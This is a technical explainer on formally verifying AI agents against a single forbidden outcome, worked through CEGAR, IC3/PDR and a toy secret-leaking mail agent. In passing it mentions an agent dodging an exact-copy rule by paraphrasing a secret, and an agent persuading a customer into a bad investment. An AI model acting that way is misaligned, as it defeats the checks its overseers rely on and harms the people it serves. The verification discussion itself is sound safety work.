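# Verifying AI agents against specific forbidden outcomes: CEGAR, IC3/PDR and their transfer to learned policies and LLM agents

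## What does it mean to check an agent against one forbidden outcome?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written requirement. Its most automated branch, model checking, dates from the early 1980s and had its first successes with computer chips and communication protocols. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with steps between them and writes down a requirement. A program then either confirms that every possible run meets the requirement or returns a run that breaks it. Property-directed verification is a family of model-checking methods that take one requirement at a time and try to ignore anything irrelevant to it. The two best known are CEGAR (counterexample-guided abstraction refinement), which starts from a crude simplification of the system and adds detail, and IC3, also called PDR (property-directed reachability), which builds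 a proof from many small facts.

The same kind of question arises for AI agents, including large language models (LLMs) that send mail, edit files or spend money through software tools. The requirement is that one named outcome, such as the leak of a particular secret, never happens. A positive answer shows only that the agent meets this requirement. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, point out that nobody can know whether a specification fully captures what its author meant, so a checker can only compare a system with its specification.

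### States, steps and policies

A model checker works on a description called a transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for robots that has a set of states, a set of actions, some initial states, and a relation that lists which state can follow which under each action. A state is a snapshot of everything the description tracks. A run starts in an initial state and follows the relation, and a state is reachable if some run arrives at it.

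Take a mail agent with access to one secret document. Four flags and a counter make up its state:

- t is 1 once the agent has read the secret
- a is 1 while the agent holds a person's approval to send
- f is 1 while the gate on outgoing mail is closed
- l is 1 once the secret has leaked
- n is the agent's position in the inbox, from 0 to 999

All five start at 0. The agent has four actions, and whatever the table does not mention stays as it was.

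| Action | Permitted when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read the secret | always | t=1, f=1, a=0 |
| Get approval | always | a=1, f=0 |
| Send mail | f=0 | l=1 if t=1 and a=0; otherwise no change |
| Browse | always | n goes up by one, and from 999 back to 0 |

The forbidden states are those with l=1, which make up half of the 16 × 1,000 = 16,000 states. Only four combinations of the flags occur: nothing has happened yet; approval without a read; a read with the gate closed; and a read with approval and the gate open. That makes 4,000 reachable states, none of them forbidden.

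A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann) defines it as a function from states to actions and restricts the transition system to the steps the policy takes. The mail agent has no fixed policy and may choose any permitted action at any time. Safety is harder to prove in this setting, but the proof covers more policies. Removing steps cannot create new runs, so if the unrestricted system never leaks, neither does any policy running inside it, whether that policy is a small neural network, an LLM with a long memory, or a model under an attacker's control.

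A policy can be safe even when the unrestricted system is not. If reading did not close the gate, the unrestricted system could leak in two steps, a read and a send. A policy that always got approval between the two would still never leak, but proving this would require analysing the policy itself. Many tools for neural policies check only whether the policy picks a bad action on any input from a given set. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and distinguishes it from multi-step verification, which follows the policy and its environment over time. A policy can pass the step-wise check at every moment and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors add up over a long run.

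### Describing, testing and proving

Someone worried about the mail agent could ask for a full description of its behaviour, which is easy to produce because it only has to map 4,000 states. For learned policies, even a partial map takes a lot of computation. Listing exactly the inputs on which a network picks an unsafe action is #P-hard, like problems that require counting all solutions rather than finding one. On the VCAS benchmark, Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while approximate methods covered about 90% of the unsafe region in under 13 seconds.

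Testing is an alternative, but it can miss a leak. Suppose a bug leaves the gate open when the agent reads the secret at exactly n=999. The shortest leak now takes 1,001 actions: 999 browses, a read and a send. Ten thousand test sessions of 500 actions each would all pass. More varied tests might catch this bug, but a finite sample of runs cannot show that no other run leaks.

The third goal is to prove that no run reaches l=1. Like the full description, the proof must cover all runs, but it only has to establish this one fact about them. It doesn't have to show that the agent answers its mail sensibly, or at all. Biere and colleagues note that engineers typically use model checkers alongside testing and simulation, and more often to find errors than to prove their absence.

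### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a secret leaking, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the agent answering every message. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this distinction precise by treating a property as a set of infinite runs. It is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to a run in the set. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a program halts with the right answer if it never halts with a wrong one (safety) and it eventually halts (liveness).

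Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, offers a practical way to tell safety properties from liveness properties. When a run violates a safety property, one can point to the place where it does so. "The agent eventually answers" is a liveness property, because no finite part of a run shows that an answer will never come. "The agent answers within 50 steps" is a safety property, because a run that reaches step 51 without an answer has violated it.

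Safety alone asks little of an agent. One that browses forever never leaks anything.

The rule about the secret depends on history, because it forbids a send that follows a read without approval in between. The flags t, a and l record that history in each state. More generally, *Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness*, a set of lecture slides from Tel Aviv University, gives the standard result that checking any safety property reduces to checking whether some finite run ends in a bad state, provided the state records enough of what came before.

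### Searching for a counterexample

A run that ends in a forbidden state is a counterexample. Early model checkers looked for one by visiting states one at a time. Many later ones use a solver. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic and other theories, so n can remain an integer instead of becoming ten separate bits. SAT is NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas. In practice, solvers do far better than this suggests. De Moura and Bjørner (2011) report in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* that SAT solvers can handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

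Bounded model checking uses such a solver to look for a counterexample of a fixed length k. The formula is

Init(x₀) ∧ Step(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ Bad(xₖ)

where ∧ means "and" and each xᵢ is a fresh copy of all the state variables. For the mail agent, Init sets everything to 0, Step encodes the table of actions, and Bad is l=1. Values that satisfy the formula spell out a leaking run step by step. If there are none, the checker tries k+1.

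The solver finds the leak at k=2 if the gate is missing altogether, but only at k=1,001 if the slip is at n=999. Biere and colleagues found in 2003 that the method beat its main rival when k was small, typically no more than 60 to 80 steps.

If a search finds no counterexample up to some bound, a longer run may still contain one. Every finite system and property has a length, which Clarke, Kroening and colleagues call the completeness threshold, such that if there is no counterexample up to that length, there is none at all. When the property only forbids a state, searching up to the distance of the farthest reachable state is enough. In the correct mail agent that distance is 1,001 steps (999 browses, a read and an approval), and nearly all of it comes from a counter unrelated to leaking.

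### Proving that there is none

Induction gets rid of the step count. Somenzi and Bradley, in *IC3*, set out what one needs, namely a condition F on states such that

1. every initial state satisfies F,
2. every step from a state that satisfies F leads to another state that satisfies F,
3. no forbidden state satisfies F.

A run then starts inside F and can never leave it. Such an F is an inductive invariant that proves safety. Each of the three checks covers at most one step, so each is a single small query to a solver.

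The obvious candidate for the mail agent is l=0. It holds in all 4,000 reachable states and passes the first and third checks, but it fails the second. A solver searching for a state with l=0 and one permitted step to l=1 returns t=1, a=0, f=0, l=0, followed by a send. No run reaches that state, because reading the secret closes the gate and only approval, which sets a=1, reopens it. The state still fails the check because the check covers every state with l=0, reachable or not. A property can therefore hold in every reachable state without being inductive, and failing the second check does not by itself give a counterexample.

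Bradley's *Understanding IC3* shows the same thing with a three-line program. It starts with x=1 and y=1, then repeatedly adds 1 to x and the old x to y. y never drops below 1, but induction on "y ≥ 1" fails because the state x=−1, y=1 satisfies the property and the next y is 0. Bradley calls such a state a counterexample to induction. Adding the fact that x ≥ 0 excludes this state, and the proof succeeds.

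The missing fact about the mail agent is that the gate stays closed while the secret is in hand without approval:

F: l=0, and if t=1 and a=0 then f=1.

Initially t=0 and l=0, so F holds. The second check goes action by action:

- Reading sets f=1, which is what the new clause demands, and leaves l alone.
- Approval sets a=1, so the clause no longer applies.
- Sending requires f=0. By the new clause, f=0 rules out t=1 with a=0, so the send cannot set l=1.
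- Browsing touches none of the flags.

No state with l=1 satisfies F, which completes the proof. Because n does not appear in the proof, the same four lines would work for an inbox with a million positions.

F admits 7,000 states, 3,000 more than the agent can reach, including some where the gate is closed before anyone has read anything. These extra states do not weaken the proof. Somenzi and Bradley describe the strongest invariant as the exact set of reachable states, and the weakest as all states except those that can lead to a violation. Any inductive invariant that proves safety lies between the two, and in this example F is the weakest. The freedom to pick a convenient one matters because the exact reachable set of a large system may have no short description.

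Induction also finds the error at n=999 without searching through a thousand steps. A read at that position leads from a state inside F to one outside it, and a single query finds that step. Whether a run can reach the state where that step begins is a separate question. Finding F is the hard part. A person can do it for four flags, and IC3/PDR is designed to do it automatically.

### Abstraction, soundness and completeness

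The proof did not use n because n was irrelevant. An abstraction leaves out such details systematically. It is a simplified transition system that allows every behaviour of the real one and possibly more. Deleting n from the mail agent leaves 16 states, and every run of the full system still has a counterpart in the smaller one. So if no run of the smaller system leaks, no run of the full system does either.

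Dropping variables is the simplest way to abstract. Vinzent and colleagues instead group states by predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as x ≤ y, and keep a step between two groups if at least one real state in the first has a step into the second. Predicates can keep a relation between variables while discarding their values. In an example from de Moura and Bjørner, a program takes and releases a lock in a loop while a counter grows without limit. Replacing the counter with one bit that records whether the counter still equals its old value is enough to prove that the program uses the lock correctly.

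Because of this extra behaviour, an abstraction may contain a run that reaches a forbidden state but that the real system cannot perform. Such a run is called a spurious counterexample, and CEGAR uses it to refine the abstraction.

A verifier is sound if the system is safe whenever the verifier reports that it is. It is complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. Checking a single abstraction is sound but incomplete, because a spurious counterexample can block the proof of a true property. Bounded model checking gives a weaker guarantee. *Bounded Model Checking* (Tripakis, 2019) explains that if the method reports a bad state as reachable, that state is reachable, and if it reports "unreachable up to n steps", no bad state can be reached within n steps. The method becomes complete only if n reaches the completeness threshold.

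Soundness in this sense applies only to the transition system as written. If the real mail program could also send the secret in a calendar invitation, a step missing from the table, the proof above would still be valid, but the secret could get out.

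## Why might one forbidden outcome be easier to check than all behaviour?

The safety proof for the mail agent needed only two short conditions, while a full description of the agent must cover 4,000 reachable states. Property-directed verification is useful to the extent that larger systems also have short safety proofs.

A safety proof can use any inductive invariant that excludes the forbidden states, while a full description must match the set of reachable states exactly, even when that set is hard to describe. Take a program that starts with x=4 and at each step replaces x with twice the next prime after x/2, giving 4, 6, 10, 14, 22 and so on. Describing these values exactly means describing the prime numbers. To prove that x never becomes 15, it is enough to show that x is always even.

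### Dropping irrelevant variables

The simplest way to use this freedom is cone-of-influence reduction. A tool starts with the variables in the property, adds every variable that can affect their next values, and repeats this until there are no more to add. It then deletes the rest.

For the mail agent, the tool starts with l. Whether a send sets l depends on t and a, and whether the agent may send depends on f. The next values of t, a and f depend only on those flags and on which action the agent takes, so the tool stops there and deletes n. The remaining 16-state system leaks exactly when the full system does, because n never blocks a step or changes its effect on the flags.

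The reduction uses only information about which variables appear where. If a bug leaves the gate open at n=999, then f depends on n, and the tool correctly keeps n. But it would also keep n if the program used a different routine at n=999 that closed the gate just as well. In that case, the old proof would still work and n would still be irrelevant to leaking, but showing this requires analysing what the two routines do, which CEGAR and IC3/PDR can do.

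### The worst case

Asking about only one outcome does not make the worst case easier. Much of the difficulty comes from compact descriptions. Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012), in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*, point out that a state space can be exponentially larger than the circuit or program that produces it. A circuit with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰. If a computer has an explicit list of states and steps, it can check whether one state leads to another in time roughly proportional to the length of the list. If it has only the circuit, the same problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. *Safety Verification of Parameterized Systems under Release-Acquire* (2021) cites similar classic results showing that trivial graph problems become NP-complete when the graphs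 are described compactly.

A single forbidden state is enough to make the problem this hard. Suppose a program uses a limited amount of memory to work out whether the first player can force a win in some board game. We can treat its memory as the state and each instruction as a step, and add a flag that turns on if the answer is yes. Checking whether the flag ever turns on means solving the game, even though the flag is only one bit. Restricting the check to the flag's cone of influence doesn't help, because the flag depends on the whole memory.

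*On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* (2010) concludes that preprocessing either the property or the system does not in general lead to a polynomial algorithm for the rest of the check, so preparing for one property in advance does not remove the difficulty. The number of properties also matters little in this theory, because a thousand forbidden outcomes joined with "or" form a single one.

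No verifier can be fast on every system unless every problem in PSPACE has a fast algorithm, which most theorists doubt. This limit doesn't determine how hard any particular system is to verify. For example, checking the mail agent with a million inbox positions is an instance of the same PSPACE-complete problem, but it has a four-line proof.

Verification is harder for programs with unbounded memory. If a command that sends the secret follows an arbitrary program, the command runs exactly when that program halts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so reachability of even one line of code is undecidable. Alur, Cerny and Weinstein (2012) note in *Algorithmic analysis of array-accessing programs* that verification is decidable when all variables have finite domains, which is the basis of many software model checkers. A sound verifier for general programs must sometimes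 run forever or give up, but it can still prove many individual programs safe.

### One output of one network

A neural network on its own has no loops and no memory, so a question about it concerns a single decision. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from ReLUs, which are nodes that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. For example, one might ask whether a collision-avoidance network ever reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

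Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete by building a SAT formula out of ReLUs. Suppose a clause has three parts, q₁, q₂ and q₃, each 1 if true and 0 if false. A few nodes can compute

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the y values of all the clauses. Its single output equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true, so asking whether one output can reach one value is as hard as SAT.

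In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof. One gap was that the construction did not properly force the network's real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1, so setting every input to 0.5 passes all its checks, whatever the formula. The repaired result is also stronger, since it shows that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

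Their proof also shows that the difficulty lies in choosing which ReLUs are active and which output 0. Once that pattern is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming answers the question in polynomial time. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the whole problem takes polynomial time.

Despite the worst case, Katz and colleagues proved several useful properties of a family of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter during the search, so their tool could ignore them. These step-wise proofs cover single decisions, not whole runs.

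### When can a short invariant be found?

The argument for narrow questions assumes that a short invariant exists and that a program can find it. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2019) examines how hard it is to find invariants in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all hold, each an "or" of simple facts. Deciding whether a system has such an invariant of polynomial length is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Roughly, a nondeterministic algorithm could guess the invariant and check it with a SAT solver. This class lies inside PSPACE, and theorists generally believe it is smaller. Looking only for short proofs therefore probably makes the worst case easier, but it is still hard.

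IC3/PDR and many related algorithms learn about a system through one kind of query, which checks whether every step from a state satisfying α leads to a state satisfying β. Feldman and colleagues also proved that any algorithm limited to such queries needs exponentially many of them in the worst case, even with unlimited computing power between queries.

The proof uses systems that each step through a hidden table of 2ⁿ true-or-false entries, whose pattern determines whether the system is safe. Suppose the answer to each query is "no" whenever that is consistent with the earlier answers. Each "no" can be justified by a single step, which reveals at most one entry. After fewer than 2ⁿ queries, enough of the table is still undetermined that two systems fit all the answers, one safe with a short invariant and the other unsafe. No way of generalising from the answers can tell them apart. This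 theorem does not cover algorithms that read the system's code directly, but the Σ₂ᴾ result still applies to them.

The same kind of query works very well for other systems. In one example, a program stores an n-bit number that starts at 0 and grows by an even amount at each step. One of n switches, set in advance, determines which bit counts as the lowest. Every bit of the forbidden value is 1, so it is odd. The invariant has n clauses of the form "if switch i is on, bit i is 0".

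An algorithm that excluded the odd states one by one would have to exclude about 6 × 10²⁰ of them for n=64. A simplified version of PDR starts with one dangerous state and drops facts from its description as long as no state reachable in at most one step matches the remaining facts. This reduces a full list of bits and switches to "switch 1 is on and bit 1 is 1", and the algorithm excludes every matching state at once. It finds the whole invariant in n² queries, or 4,096 for n=64. Feldman and colleagues also proved that algorithms which can only test complete candidate invariants need exponentially many queries on the class of systems this example illustrates. PDR has an advantage because it can test one clause at a time. The simplified version is reliable here because every reachable state in this class is at most one step from the start. In other systems, it might exclude a state that is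 reachable in two steps.

Invariants are also easier to find when each clause mentions only a few variables. The mail agent's F has one clause about l and another about t, a and f. With n written as ten bits, the agent has 14 true-or-false variables, and only 3,304 clauses mention three or fewer of them. The Houdini algorithm starts with all the clauses that hold initially and repeatedly discards those that some step can break. Each failed check removes at least one clause, so the algorithm finishes after at most 3,304 failures, and it keeps F's clauses. For any fixed clause length, the number of solver calls is polynomial in the number of variables, but it still grows quickly. A system with 1,000 variables has about 1.3 billion clauses that mention three or fewer.

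### Boundaries of an invariant

Longer clauses need another condition, such as the "fence condition" in *Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (Feldman, Sagiv and colleagues, 2020). It requires every state just outside the invariant (one that changing a single bit would bring inside) to lead to a forbidden state within k steps. An algorithm that builds up a candidate invariant can then use a short bounded search to avoid adding states that do not belong. If the invariant is also a short "or" of "and"s with no negated variables, the algorithm finds it in a linear number of rounds.

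*Invariant Inference With Provable Complexity From the Monotone Theory* (Feldman and Shoham, 2022) extended this to any invariant that meets the fence condition and is short both as an "and" of "or"s and as an "or" of "and"s. Anything a small decision tree can express is short in both forms. The number of solver calls is polynomial in the two lengths and the number of variables. The mail agent meets the fence condition with k=1, since in every state outside F a leak has already happened or can happen with one send.

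The fence condition is fragile. Feldman and colleagues showed that if an engineer adds a variable to record something about the existing ones, an invariant that omits the new variable cannot satisfy the condition.

They also give an example where computing exactly which states are dangerous would be a mistake. A system has n switches, all on at the start, and some of them, including switch 1, form a group J. A step can move an "off" from one switch in J to another, turn on two switches in J that are off, or set the switches outside J arbitrarily. The forbidden state has switch 1 off and all the others on. The short proof is that every switch in J stays on. The dangerous states, meaning those that can lead to the forbidden one, have an odd number of switches off in J, and the formula for the remaining states, written as an "or" of "and"s, is exponentially long. Here the short invariant is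 the exact set of reachable states, which is the strongest invariant, whereas the mail agent's F was the weakest. A method that always computed the strongest invariant, or always the weakest, would miss some short proofs.

### Facts that summarise other facts

Even the odd-or-even condition becomes short if the proof may define new facts. The first new fact is true when exactly one of the first two switches in J is off. The second is true when either the first fact is true or the third switch is off, but not both, and so on through the group. Each definition is short, and the last fact is true exactly when an odd number of switches in J are off.

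Ordinary PDR cannot introduce facts like these. Luka and Vizel explain in *Property Directed Reachability with Extended Resolution* (2025) that the Resolution proof system can reproduce PDR's proofs for bounded runs with only polynomial growth. Resolution has no short proof of some simple truths, such as that n+1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one pigeon per hole. Some safe systems therefore have no short PDR proof.

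PDRER looks for pairs of clauses such as "a or b or C" and "not a or not b or C". It defines y to mean that exactly one of a and b is true, and replaces the pair with "y or C". On hardware competition problems from 2019, 2020 and 2024, PDRER solved more problems than PDR in less time, and its proofs were shorter in almost every case. PDRER adds new facts only where clauses fit one of three templates, because there is no general rule for choosing useful facts.

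Checking for one forbidden outcome is easier than checking all behaviour when the outcome depends on few facts, or on facts that summarise many others. For example, the mail agent may have read thousands of messages, but the flag t records only whether it has read the secret, which is all that matters about its reading for this property.

### Dense networks

Checking only one output may not shrink the problem much in a dense neural network. In a fully connected network, every node has a nonzero weight from every node in the previous layer, so the cone of influence of one output includes every hidden node and every input. Checking one output instead of all of them therefore removes only the other output nodes.

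Many of these connections may still be too weak to affect a particular property. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, use this in a form of CEGAR for properties such as "the output never exceeds c". They first split nodes so that raising any one node's value can only move the output in one direction. Then they merge similar nodes or replace some with constants, ensuring that the smaller network's output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output never exceeds c, the original's doesn't either.

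In one small example, the original network outputs 5 for a certain input. Merging two nodes raises the output to 15, while replacing one of them with a constant raises it only to 7. With c=10, the merged network would produce a false alarm at that input, but the network with the constant would not. On standard benchmarks, the method cut an existing verifier's running time by up to 86.3%, roughly a sevenfold speedup, but the worst case is still exponential.

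The mail agent's designer put t into the system, but training a large language model does not guarantee that any small set of its internal values records whether it has read a secret. A short invariant about the model's internals might exist, but nobody has a general way to identify the facts it would use.

### Narrow and broad properties

"Never send this file outside" can be a narrow property if all outgoing data passes through one program, depending on what "this file" means. If it means an exact copy, the program only has to compare outgoing data with the file, but an agent could get around the rule by paraphrasing. If it means any information from the file, the property is broad, because each decision depends on the meaning of a message and on everything the agent has read. A stricter rule makes the property narrow by forbidding the agent to send anything outside without approval after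 it has opened the file. The program then needs only one flag, which records whether the agent has opened the file, and doesn't have to interpret messages, but it also blocks some harmless mail. The proof can treat the LLM's choices as arbitrary, so the density of the network no longer matters.

"Never cause harm" is also one property, but it has no such summary. Whether an email does harm depends on who reads it, what they already believe and what they do next. A transition system that could express the property would have to include those people and their circumstances, and a tool could safely delete almost none of its variables.

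A verifier can prove a long list of narrow rules one at a time, because if each rule has its own inductive invariant, all the invariants together are also inductive. But the list covers only the harms that somebody thought to write down. For example, an agent could keep every secret and stay within every spending limit, yet still persuade a customer to put their savings into a bad investment.

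## How does CEGAR decide which details matter?

You can't tell from a narrow rule alone which parts of a system affect whether it holds. Cone-of-influence reduction traces which variables appear in which formulas and keeps everything that might matter. CEGAR instead starts with almost no detail and adds more only when missing detail has caused a false alarm.

The loop comes from *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000):

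1. Build an abstraction by sorting the system's states into groups. One group leads to another if at least one state in the first has a step into the second.
2. Search for a path from a group with an initial state to a group with a forbidden one. If there is no such path, report that the system is safe.
3. If there is one, check whether the real system can follow it. If it can, report a counterexample.
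4. Otherwise, split a group so that the path disappears, and go back to step 2.

In one of their examples, a system has states 1 to 12 in four groups of three, and the search finds a path through all four groups in order. To test the path, the tool takes the initial states in the first group, computes every state they can reach in one step, keeps those in the second group, and continues in the same way. This leaves states 1, 2 and 3 in the first group, 4, 5 and 6 in the second, and only 9 in the third. State 9 has no step into the last group, so the path is spurious.

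The abstraction allowed the last step because state 7 is in the same group as state 9 and has a step into the last group, although the path never reaches state 7. Putting 7 and 9 in different groups removes the path. State 8 can go in either group.

Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest groups is NP-hard with states like 8, but takes only polynomial time without them. Their tool uses a fast heuristic that always removes the path but may create more groups than necessary, so CEGAR doesn't guarantee that it keeps only the details that matter.

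CEGAR can still leave out a lot of detail. On a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 350 variables, the tool abstracted 144 of them, refined three times and found a previously unknown bug. Two other model checkers, one using cone-of-influence reduction, failed on the same design.

### Predicate abstraction

A large system has too many states to sort one by one. Predicate abstraction, which goes back to Graf and Saidi's *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, sorts them by their answers to a few true-or-false questions. Given predicates p₁, …, pₖ, the abstract state of a real state s is the list of answers

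h(s) = (p₁(s), …, pₖ(s))

with 1 for true and 0 for false. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, defines the rest of the abstraction as follows:

- An abstract state b is initial if some initial state s has h(s) = b.
- There is a step from b to b′ if some real step from s to s′ has h(s) = b and h(s′) = b′.
- b is forbidden if some forbidden state s has h(s) = b.

A solver can answer each of these questions without listing the real states. For the second, it looks for values of x and x′ that satisfy

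b(x) ∧ Step(x, x′) ∧ b′(x′)

where b(x) means that x gives the answers in b. This works even if the system has infinitely many states, because k predicates never produce more than 2ᵏ abstract ones.

If the search finds no path to a forbidden abstract state, the real states that belong to the reachable abstract states form an inductive invariant that proves safety. Jhala and McMillan, in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement*, describe it as the strongest inductive invariant that can be built from the given predicates using "and", "or" and "not". Finding an invariant therefore becomes a matter of finding the right predicates. CEGAR automates this choice, which Graf and Saidi left to the user.

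### Running the loop on the mail agent

The mail agent's forbidden states are those with l=1, so l is the natural first predicate. It groups the real states into two abstract states of 8,000 each. The solver finds a step from l=0 to l=1, because a send leaks the secret if t=1, a=0 and f=0. The abstraction therefore contains a one-action path to a forbidden state, "send, leak".

The real agent starts with t=0, and a send from there changes nothing, so the path is spurious. The agent starts in one of the 8,000 states with l=0, and a send causes a leak in 1,000 of the others (one for each value of n). The abstraction has to separate the starting state from those 1,000.

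A weakest precondition shows how to do this. Here it is the most general condition on the state before a step under which the step leads to a given outcome. A tool can compute it by rewriting formulas. If the step assigns a new value to a variable, the tool substitutes that value into the outcome, and if the step has a guard, the tool adds the guard with "and". For the outcome l=1 and the action "send", the result is

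f=0 and (l=1, or t=1 and a=0)

The condition does not mention n, because sending neither uses nor changes it. Splitting the condition into its simplest parts gives three new predicates, t, a and f. The refined abstraction has 16 abstract states, of which the search reaches four:

| Abstract state (all with l=0) | After a read | After approval | After a send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: t=0, a=0, f=0 | Gate closed | Approved, unread | Start |
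| Approved, unread: t=0, a=1, f=0 | Gate closed | Approved, unread | Approved, unread |
| Gate closed: t=1, a=0, f=1 | Gate closed | Approved, read | not permitted |
| Approved, read: t=1, a=1, f=0 | Gate closed | Approved, read | Approved, read |

Browsing changes none of them. No entry in the table has l=1, so the agent is safe. One refinement was enough, and the search visited four abstract states, while the raw variables have 16,000 combinations.

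The tool could also have kept the weakest precondition whole, as a single predicate q. The agent starts with l=0 and q false, and every action leaves l=0 and q false, so the search reaches only one abstract state. That state covers exactly the 7,000 real states that satisfy the hand-made invariant F. Splitting q into parts gave the 4,000 reachable states instead, and both proofs are valid.

Keeping conditions whole worked well here, but Graf and Saidi recommend splitting them because an abstraction with unsplit predicates usually loses too much information. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann also split theirs in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, because their program accepts only simple predicates.

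CEGAR also handles the case where cone-of-influence reduction failed. In that case, the program uses a different routine at n=999, which also closes the gate. The solver searches all values of n for a read that leaves the gate open and finds none, so the same four predicates complete the proof without adding one about n.

### Interpolants

A weakest precondition describes every way in which the rest of a path could succeed, which can bring in facts that have nothing to do with why the path fails. Craig interpolants give a tool more freedom to leave such facts out. Take two formulas A and B that cannot both be true. An interpolant is a formula I such that

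- A implies I,
- I and B cannot both be true,
- I uses only variables that appear in both A and B.

The tool applies this to a spurious path by cutting the path at some point. A describes the part before the cut, and B describes the part after it, including arrival in a forbidden state. They share only the variables that describe the state at the cut, so I is a statement about that state. It is true after the first part of the path and gives a reason the rest cannot follow.

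A tool can compute one such statement for every point on the path, so that each statement, combined with the step that follows it, implies the next statement. Rümmer shows that adding all these statements as predicates removes every path of that length to a forbidden state. These interpolants come from the solver's proof that the path is impossible, which tends to include only the facts needed to rule the path out.

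For the mail agent's first spurious path, "l=0 and t=0" is an interpolant at the start, so the tool adds only t. The next abstraction allows a leak through a read followed by a send. The real agent cannot do this because reading closes the gate, so the tool adds f. The third abstraction allows a read, an approval and a send. The real agent cannot follow this path either, because approval sets a=1, so the tool adds the predicate a. Interpolation reached the same four predicates in three refinements instead of one, but it would have stopped earlier if fewer predicates had been enough.

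This economy matters more in large programs. In *Abstractions from proofs*, Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2004) added interpolation to the BLAST model checker and used it on C programs with more than 130,000 lines. They report that methods with less economical abstractions could not handle programs of this size.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) still uses weakest preconditions to find new predicates for systems whose states are graphs.

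### Lazy abstraction

The basic loop builds a new abstraction after every refinement and uses every predicate throughout the program. This wastes work if only one part of the program needs a predicate. *Lazy Abstraction*, by Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues, describes how BLAST avoids this waste by growing a single tree of program paths. Each node has its own predicates and records what is known about the program's state at that point.

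When a path in the tree reaches an error, BLAST works backwards and computes the weakest precondition at each node. It stops at the first node where this condition contradicts the facts recorded at that node. The program can't follow the path from there to the error, so BLAST adds new predicates only from this "pivot" node onwards. If BLAST gets back to the start of the program without finding a contradiction, the error is real.

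The example program must never take a lock it already holds or release one it does not hold. An optional first loop uses the variable got_lock, and the main loop ends when the variables new and old are equal. At first, BLAST tracks only whether the program holds the lock.

In the main loop, BLAST finds a spurious path that releases the lock twice, so it adds the predicate new=old. It then moves on to the optional loop, where it has to track whether got_lock is 0. It adds this predicate only there and leaves the finished part of the tree unchanged. The optional loop always leads into the main loop with the lock free. BLAST has already checked the main loop from that state, so it can stop.

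How much this saves depends on the program. A 370-line driver needed 28 predicates in total but at most 18 at any one point, which reduces the largest possible number of predicate combinations about a thousandfold. In three of the six programs tested, including the largest, a single point needed every predicate.

Reusing old parts of the tree can also cause an endless loop. Henzinger and colleagues give an example in which BLAST adds a predicate along one path, keeps a neighbouring branch that lacks it, and then keeps rebuilding the same spurious path below that branch. Discarding everything below the pivot prevents this, but BLAST then has to repeat some work.

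Newer tools often avoid building the full abstraction. The Impact algorithm, for example, computes new interpolants for each path it considers instead of storing predicates for reuse.

### When the answer is reliable

A "safe" verdict from CEGAR is sound even if the tool chose its predicates badly, because every abstraction it builds includes every run of the real system. A reported counterexample is also reliable, because the tool has checked it against the real system.

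The remaining risk is that the tool never finishes. Clarke and colleagues proved that their method always finishes on a finite system. Each refinement splits a group, and every group must contain at least one state, so the number of splits is limited. The mail agent has 16,000 states, so a tool that starts with two groups can make at most 15,998 splits.

CEGAR can still take a long time to finish. Suppose the gate does stay open when the agent reads the secret at n=999. With the predicates l, t, a and f, the abstraction contains the path "read, send". The real agent cannot follow this path from n=0, so the tool computes the weakest precondition and adds the predicate n=999. The next path, "browse, read, send", adds n=998, and the one after that adds n=997. The tool finds the real leak only after 1,000 refinements, 999 of which each add one value of n.

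### Refinement that never ends

In a program with unbounded numbers, the same pattern can go on forever. Jhala and McMillan give this example:

- Set x to i and y to j.
- While x is not 0, subtract 1 from both x and y.
- At the end, if i=j, check that y=0.

The check always succeeds, because if i=j then x and y stay equal. But a spurious path that skips the loop gives predicates such as x=0 and y=0. A path that goes round once gives x=1 and y=1, and each further trip round the loop gives another such pair. Each refinement removes the latest path without capturing the general reason the check succeeds. The predicates i=j, x=0 and x=y would have been enough.

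Interpolants can fail in the same way. A solver may produce x=i−1 and y=j−1 for a path that goes through the loop once, and larger constants for longer paths.

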